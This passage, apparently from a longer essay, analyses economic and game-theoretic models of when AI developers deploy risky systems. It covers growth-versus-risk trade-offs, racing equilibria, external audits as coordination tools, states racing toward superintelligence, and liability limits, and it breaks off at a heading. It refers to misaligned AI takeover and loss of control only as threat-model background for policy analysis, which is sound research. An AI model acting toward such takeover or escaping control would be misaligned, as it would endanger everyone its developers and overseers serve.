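A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites among earlier work on timing, considers when to deploy a superintelligence if the only goal is to maximise humanity's chance of survival. Each year there is some chance that humanity goes extinct from causes such as nuclear war or engineered disease. An aligned superintelligence would end that danger, but an unaligned one would itself cause extinction. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves humanity exposed to the other dangers. The best time to deploy is when the proportional increase in the chance of a safe launch from waiting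 another year equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes.

If deployment risk falls at a rate r and the background risk is b, this condition becomes

p = b/(b + r)

If r is 10 per cent a year, the threshold is about 1 per cent when the background risk b is 0.1 per cent a year, and about 9 per cent when b is an illustrative 1 per cent a year. A higher background risk makes waiting more dangerous, so it justifies a riskier launch.

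A selfish actor uses a higher background risk because he also counts dangers to himself that would not end humanity. A government that fears a nuclear attack may put its own risk of destruction near 1 per cent a year, even if most of the world's people would survive the war. It would then deploy once the risk from AI fell to 9 per cent, although waiting until it fell to 1 per cent would be best for humanity. An individual also counts old age and illness. The average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. With that number, Binder's formula gives a threshold of about 19 per cent, almost the same as Bostrom's own model gives for the same rate of safety progress.

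These figures depend heavily on the inputs, and nobody knows the yearly risk of extinction precisely. The low threshold for humanity also assumes that its long-run future matters a great deal. Someone who counts only people alive today, as Bostrom does in this paper, would not get a threshold of 1 per cent. But anyone who gives the future that much weight should expect a selfish developer to launch too early, even if the developer has no rival and has estimated the risk correctly.

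A safety advance can therefore trigger a dangerous deployment. Suppose a system carries a 12 per cent risk of catastrophe, the developer's threshold is 9 per cent and humanity's is 1 per cent. The developer holds back until researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk to 5 per cent, then deploys at once. The safety advance has raised the immediate chance of a catastrophe from this system from zero to 5 per cent. Binder calls this a risk compensation effect.

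Whether the technique does harm overall depends on what would have happened without it. If the risk would have kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the developer would have reached his 9 per cent threshold in under three years and deployed at that risk rather than at 5 per cent, so the technique made the launch both earlier and safer. The technique would be harmful if, without it, a government would have had time to forbid any launch with a risk above 1 per cent, or the developer would have given up on the system.

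### How quickly extra wealth loses value

Developers may also hope to become rich, but money is a weaker reason to risk death than a longer life is. The Stanford economist Charles Jones explains why in *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), a paper on whether faster economic growth is worth a risk of human extinction. He uses the same rule as before, that a one-off risk is worth accepting if it is below 1 − U₀/U₁.

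Jones's planner acts for everyone but weighs risk much as a selfish person would. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction the same as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person faces a 10 per cent chance of dying either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, which would justify more caution.

His results depend on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). A higher γ means that extra consumption loses value faster and that people are more averse to risk. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can rise without limit, but when γ is 2, it has an upper limit however much consumption grows.

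The ceiling explains why great wealth can justify so little risk. Jones starts from estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. With γ at 2, this means the average American has 6 units of well-being a year, and infinite wealth could raise that only to 7. If Americans would otherwise never get any richer, the threshold for infinite wealth would be 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring them half the benefit anyway, so the threshold falls to about 7 per cent.

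For an AI that raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year, Jones finds these thresholds:

| How fast extra wealth loses value | Faster growth only | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ close to 1) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Halving the death rate would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years in his model. This greatly raises the threshold for acceptable risk because the years gained are in the same units as the years a catastrophe would take away, and an extra year of life does not lose value the way a second house does.

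In a simpler version of the model, society can run a risky AI for as long as it likes, with 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. With γ at 1, the best choice is to run it for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. With γ at 2, the best choice is to stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all at either value of γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks, and since doubling the risk can change the best choice from 40 years to none, readers should not rely much on any particular figure.

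Jones's model leaves out the option of delaying while safety improves. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds a pause to the model. Houlden corrected a coding error in August 2025, and the new results include cases where pausing is the best choice.

Jones concludes that rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives than poor people, since they gain less from each extra dollar. By his numbers, with γ at 2, an AI executive who consumes ten times the American average already has 6.9 of the 7 possible units of well-being, so even infinite wealth would justify only about a 1.4 per cent risk of death. If executives only wanted to buy more things, premise 2 would look fairly strong.

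### Power, glory and discovery

A rich executive who accepts a much larger risk must want something besides more money. It could be a longer life, as in Bostrom's model, or something else that money doesn't buy. Bostrom notes in passing that some people might have personal reasons, such as "glory, profit, influence", for speeding up superintelligence. Häggström thinks that glory and ambition drive Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, more than commercial incentives do. This is one critic's reading of Amodei's essays, and outsiders have no reliable way to check it.

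Carlsmith's list of reasons to deploy a risky system includes profit, power, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress and the hope of curing diseases. Some of these motives weaken less than the desire for consumption as a person gets richer. Someone with nine houses gains little from a tenth, but might still care enormously about being the person who built the first superintelligence. Any such motive raises U₁ in the formula, and therefore the risk the developer will accept. A leader who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and keeps building may be acting rationally, given what that leader wants.

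A developer's wish to cure diseases need not be selfish, but it also raises the risk he will accept. If he believes that success would save millions of lives, he can accept a risk to himself that he would refuse for money. His concern for others makes him more careful only if he also gives full weight to the people his system might kill.

Carlsmith points out that people often risk their lives for power, glory or discovery. Soldiers, explorers and mountaineers have accepted serious chances of death for less than control of the most powerful technology in history. Most of them could hope to be remembered if they died. Human extinction would leave nobody to remember a developer, which should make one who wants glory more cautious. It would be less likely to deter a developer who mainly wants to see whether the AI will work.

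## What a shared danger does when developers compete

A developer with no rivals can prevent a catastrophe by never deploying its system, but if it has rivals, it can hold back and still die when one of them deploys. Premise 3 of the shared-fate argument, that the developer's own caution changes the outcome, may therefore be false even for a developer that would suffer the full harm and dislikes the gamble.

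Researchers have studied the problem with game theory, which deals with choices whose results depend on what others choose. They look for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which nobody would do better by changing only their own choice. In some of their models, even an enormous shared danger doesn't slow a race, while in others a large enough danger stops it. The models differ mainly in what a cautious developer can expect its rivals to do.

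### How bad it is to lose

Much of the later work builds on a model from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can skimp on safety to go faster. The winner's safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and notes that a disaster gives every team a payoff of zero. The model therefore assumes Premise 1, because a disaster hurts all the teams equally, including the one that caused it.

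A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 minus its *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the team considers a rival's safe win compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's safe win as much as its own, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

Suppose, using invented odds, that two evenly matched teams are perfectly safe, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent by cutting its safety to 90 per cent. With no enmity, the cut would only add danger. Once enmity is above 0.3, the better chance of winning outweighs the added risk of disaster. The other team can make the same calculation, and if both cut safety, their odds of winning stay even while the risk of disaster rises. Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity can both increase the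 danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill in building the AI.

Shah's view that racing is a bad trade for each party individually fits a race in which the competitors feel little enmity toward each other. It fits less well if a government expects the loser to live under the winner's rule, or if a founder would hate to see a particular competitor succeed. Fear of disaster restrains such competitors only to the extent that they think disaster is worse than losing.

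### The cancellation effect

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of a shared disaster may not restrain a competing developer at all, even if the disaster would be far worse than losing.

In a hypothetical case, two developers each have a system ready to deploy. Without a catastrophe, deploying first is worth 100 and coming second is worth nothing. A catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each developer, and there is a 20 per cent chance of one whoever deploys. On average, deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. Letting the rival deploy is worth −200, because the developer faces the same risk of catastrophe with no chance of gaining the 100. Each developer therefore prefers to deploy, even though it expects a net loss from doing so.

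If the catastrophe were ten times worse, deploying would be worth −1,920 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −2,000. The difference is still 80, the value of an 80 per cent chance of a prize of 100. The developer faces the catastrophe whether it leads or follows, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its choice. Tan calls this the *cancellation effect*.

In his general version, π is the chance that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, S the follower's share of it, D the cost of catastrophe to each player and I the cost of deploying:

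leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

Both lines contain the same loss, (1 − π)D, so it cancels when they are compared. Leading beats following when V > I/((1 − 2S)π), whatever the size of D.

D does affect whether deploying is worthwhile in itself. In the invented case, a developer would expect to gain from deploying only if the prize were above 250, or above 2,500 with the worse catastrophe. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of prizes at which developers deploy despite expecting a loss. The range grows as the catastrophe gets worse, because deploying becomes unprofitable at larger prizes but no developer becomes less willing to go first.

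Tan and Shah both compare AI with nuclear weapons but reach opposite conclusions. Shah expected more caution with AI because whoever causes the destruction also suffers it. Tan points out that in a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't strike can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to hold back. In the AI race Tan describes, holding back doesn't give a developer that safety.

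### When the danger does not cancel

The result depends on two assumptions, that the rival's system is exactly as risky as the developer's own and that the rival will certainly deploy it. The table shows the effect of changing each assumption in the invented case.

| What happens | Payoff if catastrophe costs 1,000 | Payoff if catastrophe costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer deploys, at 20% risk | −120 | −1,920 |
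| An equally risky rival deploys | −200 | −2,000 |
| A safer rival deploys, at 10% risk | −100 | −1,000 |
| A riskier rival deploys, at 30% risk | −300 | −3,000 |
| Nobody deploys | 0 | 0 |

If the rival's risk is 10 per cent, waiting is worth −100 and the developer does better to let the rival go first. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger the reason to wait. If the rival's risk is 30 per cent, a worse catastrophe gives the developer an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". He discusses only developers who think they are the safer ones, but by the same formula a developer that knew it was the more careless one should let its rival go first. However, two developers can each believe they are the safer one, and then their fear of catastrophe makes both hurry.

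The bottom row matters more because it includes the best result in the table: both developers get 0 if neither deploys. A developer's best choice therefore depends on how likely its rival is to deploy. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, deploying is better only when that probability is above 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, waiting has an expected payoff of −120 (60 per cent of −200), the same as deploying. If the loss would be 10,000, waiting is better unless the developer is at least 96 per cent sure that its rival will deploy. The size of the catastrophe therefore affects the choice unless the developer is certain what its rival will do.

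Tan's game starts when the race is already under way, and he treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider the earlier choice of whether to race. By Tan's account, they find that cooperation can be stable if the cost of misalignment risk exceeds the advantage of moving first. The invented case meets that condition, with an expected cost of 200 and an advantage of 80. Both results can hold for the same payoffs because each developer will wait or deploy according to what it expects the other to do.

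This makes Tan's conclusion about small disasters too strong. He argues that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, because it would otherwise only persuade people that D is large, and D cancels out. But a disaster could also change what developers expect of each other. If it frightened both companies, and each could see that the other was frightened, a company that had thought its rival 90 per cent likely to deploy might now think it 50 per cent likely. In the invented case, that drop is enough to make waiting the better choice.

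### Making the winner pay or share

Tan's own remedies would change developers' payoffs rather than their expectations. One is liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. The follower does not pay it, so it does not cancel out. Nobody could collect after an extinction, so Tan would have the developer post a bond or put money in escrow before deploying, and lose the money if it deployed without an independent safety certificate.

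Tan calculates that the liability has to be 2D, twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, for a developer to be as cautious as a planner who cares about both players. In the invented case, that would be 2,000, payable if the system turned out to be misaligned. A much smaller sum could change this decision. A developer that was sure to lose its deposit would prefer to wait if the deposit was more than 80. But Tan accepts that no company or state could put up twice the loss from global ruin, and that a developer might give up a deposit willingly if it expected to dominate everyone else.

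Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. If the winner had to hand over half, leading and following would both be worth −160 in the invented case, and neither developer would have a reason to go first. When deploying is expensive, a share of less than half is enough. He bases the idea on the *windfall clause*, an advance commitment to share extraordinary profits from AI. In the earlier model's terms, sharing lowers enmity because it makes a rival's success less bad for the loser. Sharing would work better for money than for power or glory, since two people cannot both be the first to build superintelligence.

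Even harm that falls entirely on the careless party may not end a race. In a model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out its own payoff but leaves the other player's untouched. The payoffs, before any setback, are:

| What the players do | Payoff to each |
|---|---|
| Both develop safely | 59 |
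| Only one develops unsafely | 121.6 to the unsafe player, 5.4 to the safe one |
| Both develop unsafely | 68 |

If the players must choose once between always being safe and always being unsafe, both choose to be unsafe whenever the chance of a setback is below about 51.5 per cent. Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, both being safe is an equilibrium, and so is both being unsafe. Above 92.1 per cent, both being safe is the only equilibrium. A player who falls behind gets so little that it would rather take a 90 per cent chance of a ruinous setback than be the only safe one. The exact percentages depend on the payoffs the modellers chose, but the case shows that players can race if losing is bad enough, even when nobody else shares the danger.

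### When rivals can slow down and respond

Developers in Tan's model take one irreversible step, but in practice a company can slow its research, see what others do and speed up again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a paper prompted by the call from Anthropic's Dario Amodei to pace frontier AI development.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing what alignment research and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a *hazard*, the rate per unit of time at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The model leaves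 out deaths and every other loss, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted those too.

To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent. The safety threshold rises half as fast as a firm can develop, and the hazard is the same however far above it a firm goes. Profits grow by 10 per cent a year if both firms race, and by 5 per cent a year, with no danger, if both keep to the threshold.

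When the hazard is below 5 per cent a year, the firms race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the threshold permanently. Neither firm regrets this, because the faster growth outweighs the danger for both. They would make the same choice together, so competition isn't really the problem in this case. Premise 2 fails, as it can for a developer with no rivals.

When the hazard is between 5 and 10 per cent, both firms would rather keep to the threshold, but racing is also an equilibrium, because a firm gains nothing by slowing down if its rival never will. Restraint can still last if each firm expects its rival to keep to the threshold for as long as the firm itself does, and to race otherwise.

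Above 10 per cent, racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead can slow to the threshold's pace, giving up 10 points of growth, and remove the danger until the other firm catches up. Slowing is worthwhile even if the rival always races. Premise 3 holds for this firm because the more advanced firm determines the danger for both.

Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If they are already far above the threshold, they race even under the strategy that would otherwise keep them at the threshold. A pause does not make existing systems safe, so both firms would face the hazard for a long time, without growth, while safety caught up. Fudenberg and Koh also find that faster safety progress favours restraint, because a firm gives up less growth by keeping to a threshold that rises quickly.

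Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Tan because their models differ in what happens after a developer holds back. In Tan's model, a rival immediately deploys something equally dangerous and leaves the cautious developer with almost nothing. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the cautious firm lowers the danger for a while, keeps earning, and can race later if its rival does. The severity of the disaster doesn't explain the disagreement, although Tan's can be arbitrarily bad and Fudenberg and Koh's costs only profits. A company a year ahead of everyone else is roughly in the position of Fudenberg and Koh's leading firm. If five companies have similar systems ready for release, each is closer to Tan's case, but only if it is nearly certain that one of the others will go ahead.

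### What rivals know about each other

AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not know how far ahead they are. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which outsiders can't see it. A firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can then race unseen for the whole delay. If the delay is two years and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm would be ahead by a year's work at full speed before its rival noticed, and it would keep that lead even if the rival then began to race.

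If the hazard is moderate, the firms can sustain restraint only if the delay is short enough. They can't sustain it at all if the hazard is low, and if the hazard is high enough, they can sustain it however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal work, such as the non-profit METR, could effectively shorten the delay. Firms might then accept inspection for selfish reasons, because it would help others believe their promises to go slowly.

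The earlier model supports almost the opposite advice. *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other. But its teams choose their level of safety only once, so what they learn can affect only how much safety they give up. They can't use it later to reward a rival's restraint or respond to a breach.

Tan expects monitoring to help early in a race and possibly to hurt near the end. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away from deploying, the leader can take its time. If they report that the leader is nearly ready, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with prize-sharing, so that a laggard would lose less by coming second.

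### Separating the prize from the danger

Competition can speed up AI development for two reasons. Each developer wants to win, and each ignores the harm its speed does to its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each contributes.

He models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A faster laboratory is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. But slower development leaves more time for safety research before AI reaches each new level. If any laboratory causes a catastrophe, all three lose everything they stood to gain.

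In Gan's main scenario, three racing laboratories get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule held all three to the same research share, chosen to maximise their joint gain, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 6 per cent. That share is chosen without regard to losses to anyone else, so a rule that included those losses could well be stricter.

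Gan separates the two causes by removing them one at a time. In one version, the prize goes to a laboratory at random, so nobody can win it by hurrying. In another, the prize still rewards speed, but each laboratory counts the harm its own research does to all three.

| Situation | Share of computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 75% |
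| They count the harm to each other, but speed still wins the prize | 3.1% | 33% |
| The prize no longer rewards speed, but they ignore the harm to each other | 0.33% | 12% |
| A common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending the race for the prize closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only the remaining 39 per cent if the laboratories already count the harm to each other. The two causes multiply each other, so neither percentage alone describes what the prize contributes, and Gan also reports their average, 65 per cent.

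In Gan's model, a shared fate does not stop laboratories from racing. Each would lose its entire stake in a catastrophe, but it weighs only its own loss, and the hope of winning gives it a strong reason to keep going. Gan measures this by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. A racing laboratory requires a reduction 33 times as large as the common rule would.

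Caution by a single laboratory does help somewhat. If one of the three alone slowed to the common rule's pace, the others would reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. This reduction is 27 per cent of what would be achieved if all three slowed down. Premise 3 is therefore partly true in this model, but the cautious laboratory gives up much of its chance at the prize, and catastrophe is still more likely than not.

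In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 per cent with two racing laboratories to 81 per cent with four. Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory immediately publishes its discoveries about AI capabilities. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. He admits that real releases come late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them. His model also covers only catastrophes caused by misalignment, so the result leaves out the risk that people might misuse what the laboratories publish.

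The figures describe a scenario rather than a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. He also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and worked out how strong the contest for the prize must be to make them do so, so the model isn't evidence that real companies race this hard. The direction of the results is more believable than their size, which changes with the assumptions. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, and the prize accounts on average for 44 per cent of the gap instead of 65.

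### The White House Accord

Gan applies his model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the President and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
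- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though it acknowledges that governments might later write the steps into law. It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster. The accord's audits could still reduce the danger by getting companies to do more safety work. In his model, if every company raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would not fall further because the companies would respond to the extra safety by racing faster, raising the share they devote to research from 50 to 75 per cent. With the same safety share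 and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 per cent.

His conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how he set up the model. The laboratories choose their speed once, so they cannot respond if a rival slows down, and an agreement that does not regulate speed cannot change their choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, audits could help if they let each company see what the others had built but not yet released. But the accord does not require companies to publish their audit results, so it does little to build trust in this way unless they choose to share them.

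### Races between states

Governments may fear losing an AI race more than companies do. A company that comes second can still sell products, but a government may expect a rival with superintelligence to disarm or rule it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between states is self-defeating even when they have such fears.

Katzke and Futerman start from two assumptions held by people who want the United States to race China. The first is that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states act rationally to survive. They argue that, if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous. A machine that can defeat the armed forces of a superpower can also threaten the state that built it once that state loses control of it. Such an advantage also requires a very sudden leap in ability, since rivals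 could keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and the race would draw researchers away from that work.

A state that kept control of its AI could still suffer from the race. Its rivals might attack its data centres to stop it from finishing, and if they could steal its work, it would lose its lead. Whoever commanded the finished system would also have overwhelming power at home, which might end democracy in a democratic state that won the race.

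Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, in which each prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11 per cent chance that the other will. That supports their claim that inspections to verify an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect. But the low figure depends on valuing mutual restraint at ten times mutual racing, and a government that was less afraid of losing control would want better evidence that the other would hold back.

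Another of their examples shows how a state might race despite knowing the danger. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. A government with maximum enmity, which regards Chinese domination as no better than extinction, will build because 10 per cent is less than 20. An agreement that reduced the 20 per cent risk to below 10 would stop it.

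Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also argue that racing is not in a state's self-interest. They start with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and add the risks of a race, including takeover by misaligned AI, misuse and nuclear war. They then revise the payoffs again because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else, since rivals can steal models, sabotage data centres or stay only slightly behind.

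| What happens | Payoff assumed by supporters of racing | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting that the winner would dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both states race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other state races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two versions, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the last, if the rival holds back, the state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. On this table alone, then, a state never does worse by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case for restraint needs a further claim, which they make outside the table, that a state which races makes its rival more likely to race. For example, the rival might be 80 per cent likely to hold back if the state held back, but only 40 per cent likely if it raced.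 Holding back would then be worth 2.4 on average and racing 1.8. These sums are only an illustration, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of their payoffs matters. They also note that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen the case for restraint.

They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, which is when Tan's cancellation effect is strongest. They say that such certainty is unrealistic, and that governments can influence what their rivals do. Two other works also suggest that states could avoid a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium, using a model in which losing control can harm a country more than winning would benefit it. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial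 General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks such as misalignment to a model of the race between states could create conditions for cooperation.

Governments, unlike companies, can also threaten to wreck a rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to deter racing with threats of sabotage, cyberattack and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. Like Tan's liability, the threat penalises only the state that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but doubt that it would last. As researchers find ways to train powerful systems with less hardware, the large data centres that make good targets will matter less. A government might also bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there, and start the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

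## Harm that is partial, delayed or falls on outsiders first

Most of the models of competition assume that in a disaster the developer loses everything it stood to gain. But after an AI failure, the developer might lose only a few customers, or nothing at all for decades, while people elsewhere suffer. Premise 1 of the shared-fate argument, that the catastrophe would reach the developer, is then only partly true, and the developer has less reason to be careful.

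### How much of the loss falls on the developer

Developers bear a large share of the loss from ordinary product failures. If bookkeeping software gets its users' accounts wrong, they demand refunds and stop paying, so the company soon suffers much of the harm itself, even without legal action. Carlsmith gives the example of house-cleaning robots. If engineers could not give them the right objectives, he would expect the robots to sell poorly rather than kill many cats.

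The company bears a smaller share of the harm when the victims aren't its customers. Suppose its AI serves its customers well but damages the computers of hospitals that never bought it. The hospitals have no subscription to cancel, so the company suffers only if they sue, a regulator steps in or its own customers object. If the damage exceeds everything the company owns, it can't pay the rest, so its share keeps shrinking as the harm grows.

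A company would lose no more money in a catastrophe that kills everyone than in an accident that bankrupts it, but its chief executive would lose much more. After a bankruptcy, he would probably still have his savings, health and family. In the catastrophe, he would lose as much as any outsider, though his death would be a tiny part of the total harm.

| Type of harm | What the company loses | What its leaders lose | Developer's share |
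|---|---|---|---|
| Product failure | Refunds and future sales | Bonuses, perhaps jobs | High |
| Harm to strangers that the company could pay for | Whatever courts, regulators and customers impose | Bonuses, perhaps jobs | High or low, depending on the law |
| Harm to strangers far beyond the company's worth | Everything it owns, at most | Jobs and shares, but not their lives | Low |
| Total catastrophe | Everything it owns | Their lives | High, in that they lose as much as anyone |

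The shared-fate argument is therefore weakest for disasters between these extremes. If an AI system crippled one country's banks, or killed a hundred thousand people on another continent, its developer might go bankrupt, but the company's leaders would be in no physical danger.

### A company worth $200 billion

A company's interests can diverge far from society's. In a hypothetical case, a company worth $200 billion can gain $20 billion by deploying a new system that has a 5 per cent chance of doing $2 trillion of harm to outsiders. Even if courts take everything the company has, it can lose only $200 billion, so its expected loss is $10 billion. That is less than the $20 billion gain, so it deploys. If a disaster would also wipe out the gain, the expected loss would be $11 billion, and the company would still deploy.

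The expected harm to society is 5 per cent of $2 trillion, or $100 billion, so deployment is a net loss for society unless the system is worth at least another $80 billion to people outside the company.

The next table varies the size of the harm. It assumes that the company's $20 billion is the only benefit and that courts make the company pay as much as it can.

| Harm if the system fails | Company's loss | Highest risk the company would accept | Highest risk that is worthwhile for society |
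|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | 20% | 20% |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $2 trillion | $200 billion | 10% | 1% |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | 10% | 0.1% |

Damage beyond $200 billion makes no difference to the company, because other people bear the excess. This is true even if the company has no rivals, whereas in Tan's race the size of the catastrophe doesn't matter to a developer because a rival would cause it anyway.

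A start-up has less to lose, so it may be more reckless. A start-up worth $2 billion that could gain $1 billion would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent, whether the possible harm was $2 billion or $2 trillion.

Some shareholders have reason to be more careful than the company. A pension fund that owns a little of every large business would lose money on its other holdings if an AI company did $2 trillion of damage to the economy. But the executives, not the fund, decide when to deploy, and they may hold much of their wealth in the company's own shares.

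### What liability can and cannot do

Liability law can make the developer pay for some of the harm by letting victims sue, but only up to what the developer can afford. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed defendants whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Such a defendant can lose no more than its assets, however large the harm, so it takes too little care and engages in risky activities too often. It also has little reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses the victims would otherwise bear.

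Suppose a $3 billion testing programme would cut the chance of disaster in the invented case from 5 to 4 per cent. Society would save $20 billion on average, but the company would save only $2 billion, less than the tests cost, so it would skip them. It also wouldn't insure itself fully, because a fair premium would be $100 billion and its own expected loss is only $10 billion.

This assumes *strict liability*, under which a company owes damages for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a *negligence* rule, it owes damages only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts accepted the tests as reasonable care, a company that ran them would owe nothing after a disaster. It would pay $3 billion to avoid an expected liability of $10 billion, but it would also be free to deploy a system with a 4 per cent chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. Judges would have to decide how much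 testing is reasonable for a technology that even its makers understand poorly.

The law professor Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts could treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category of American law that already covers blasting with explosives. Since victims cannot collect after the worst disasters, Weil would make developers pay for that risk earlier, through punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. He would also require developers to carry insurance.

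In the invented case, the company could pay for only $200 billion of a $2 trillion disaster. At a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the other $1.8 trillion amounts to $90 billion of expected harm that no court could recover afterwards. Suppose the same flaw has a 50 per cent chance of first causing a $100 million accident. To charge the company for that $90 billion, a court would have to award punitive damages of $180 billion after the accident.

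The company could just about pay, but the award would be 1,800 times the damage. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the United States Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's approach would probably need new legislation to allow awards this large. It would also fail if the first serious accident was the catastrophe itself.

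Compulsory insurance makes a developer pay before any accident happens. A premium of $100 billion would stop the company from deploying, as it should. But no single insurer could pay out $2 trillion, so an insurer, like the developer, would treat the largest disasters as costing no more than its own assets. Tan's deposit, which a developer would put up before deploying, has the same limit.

### The dangerous valley

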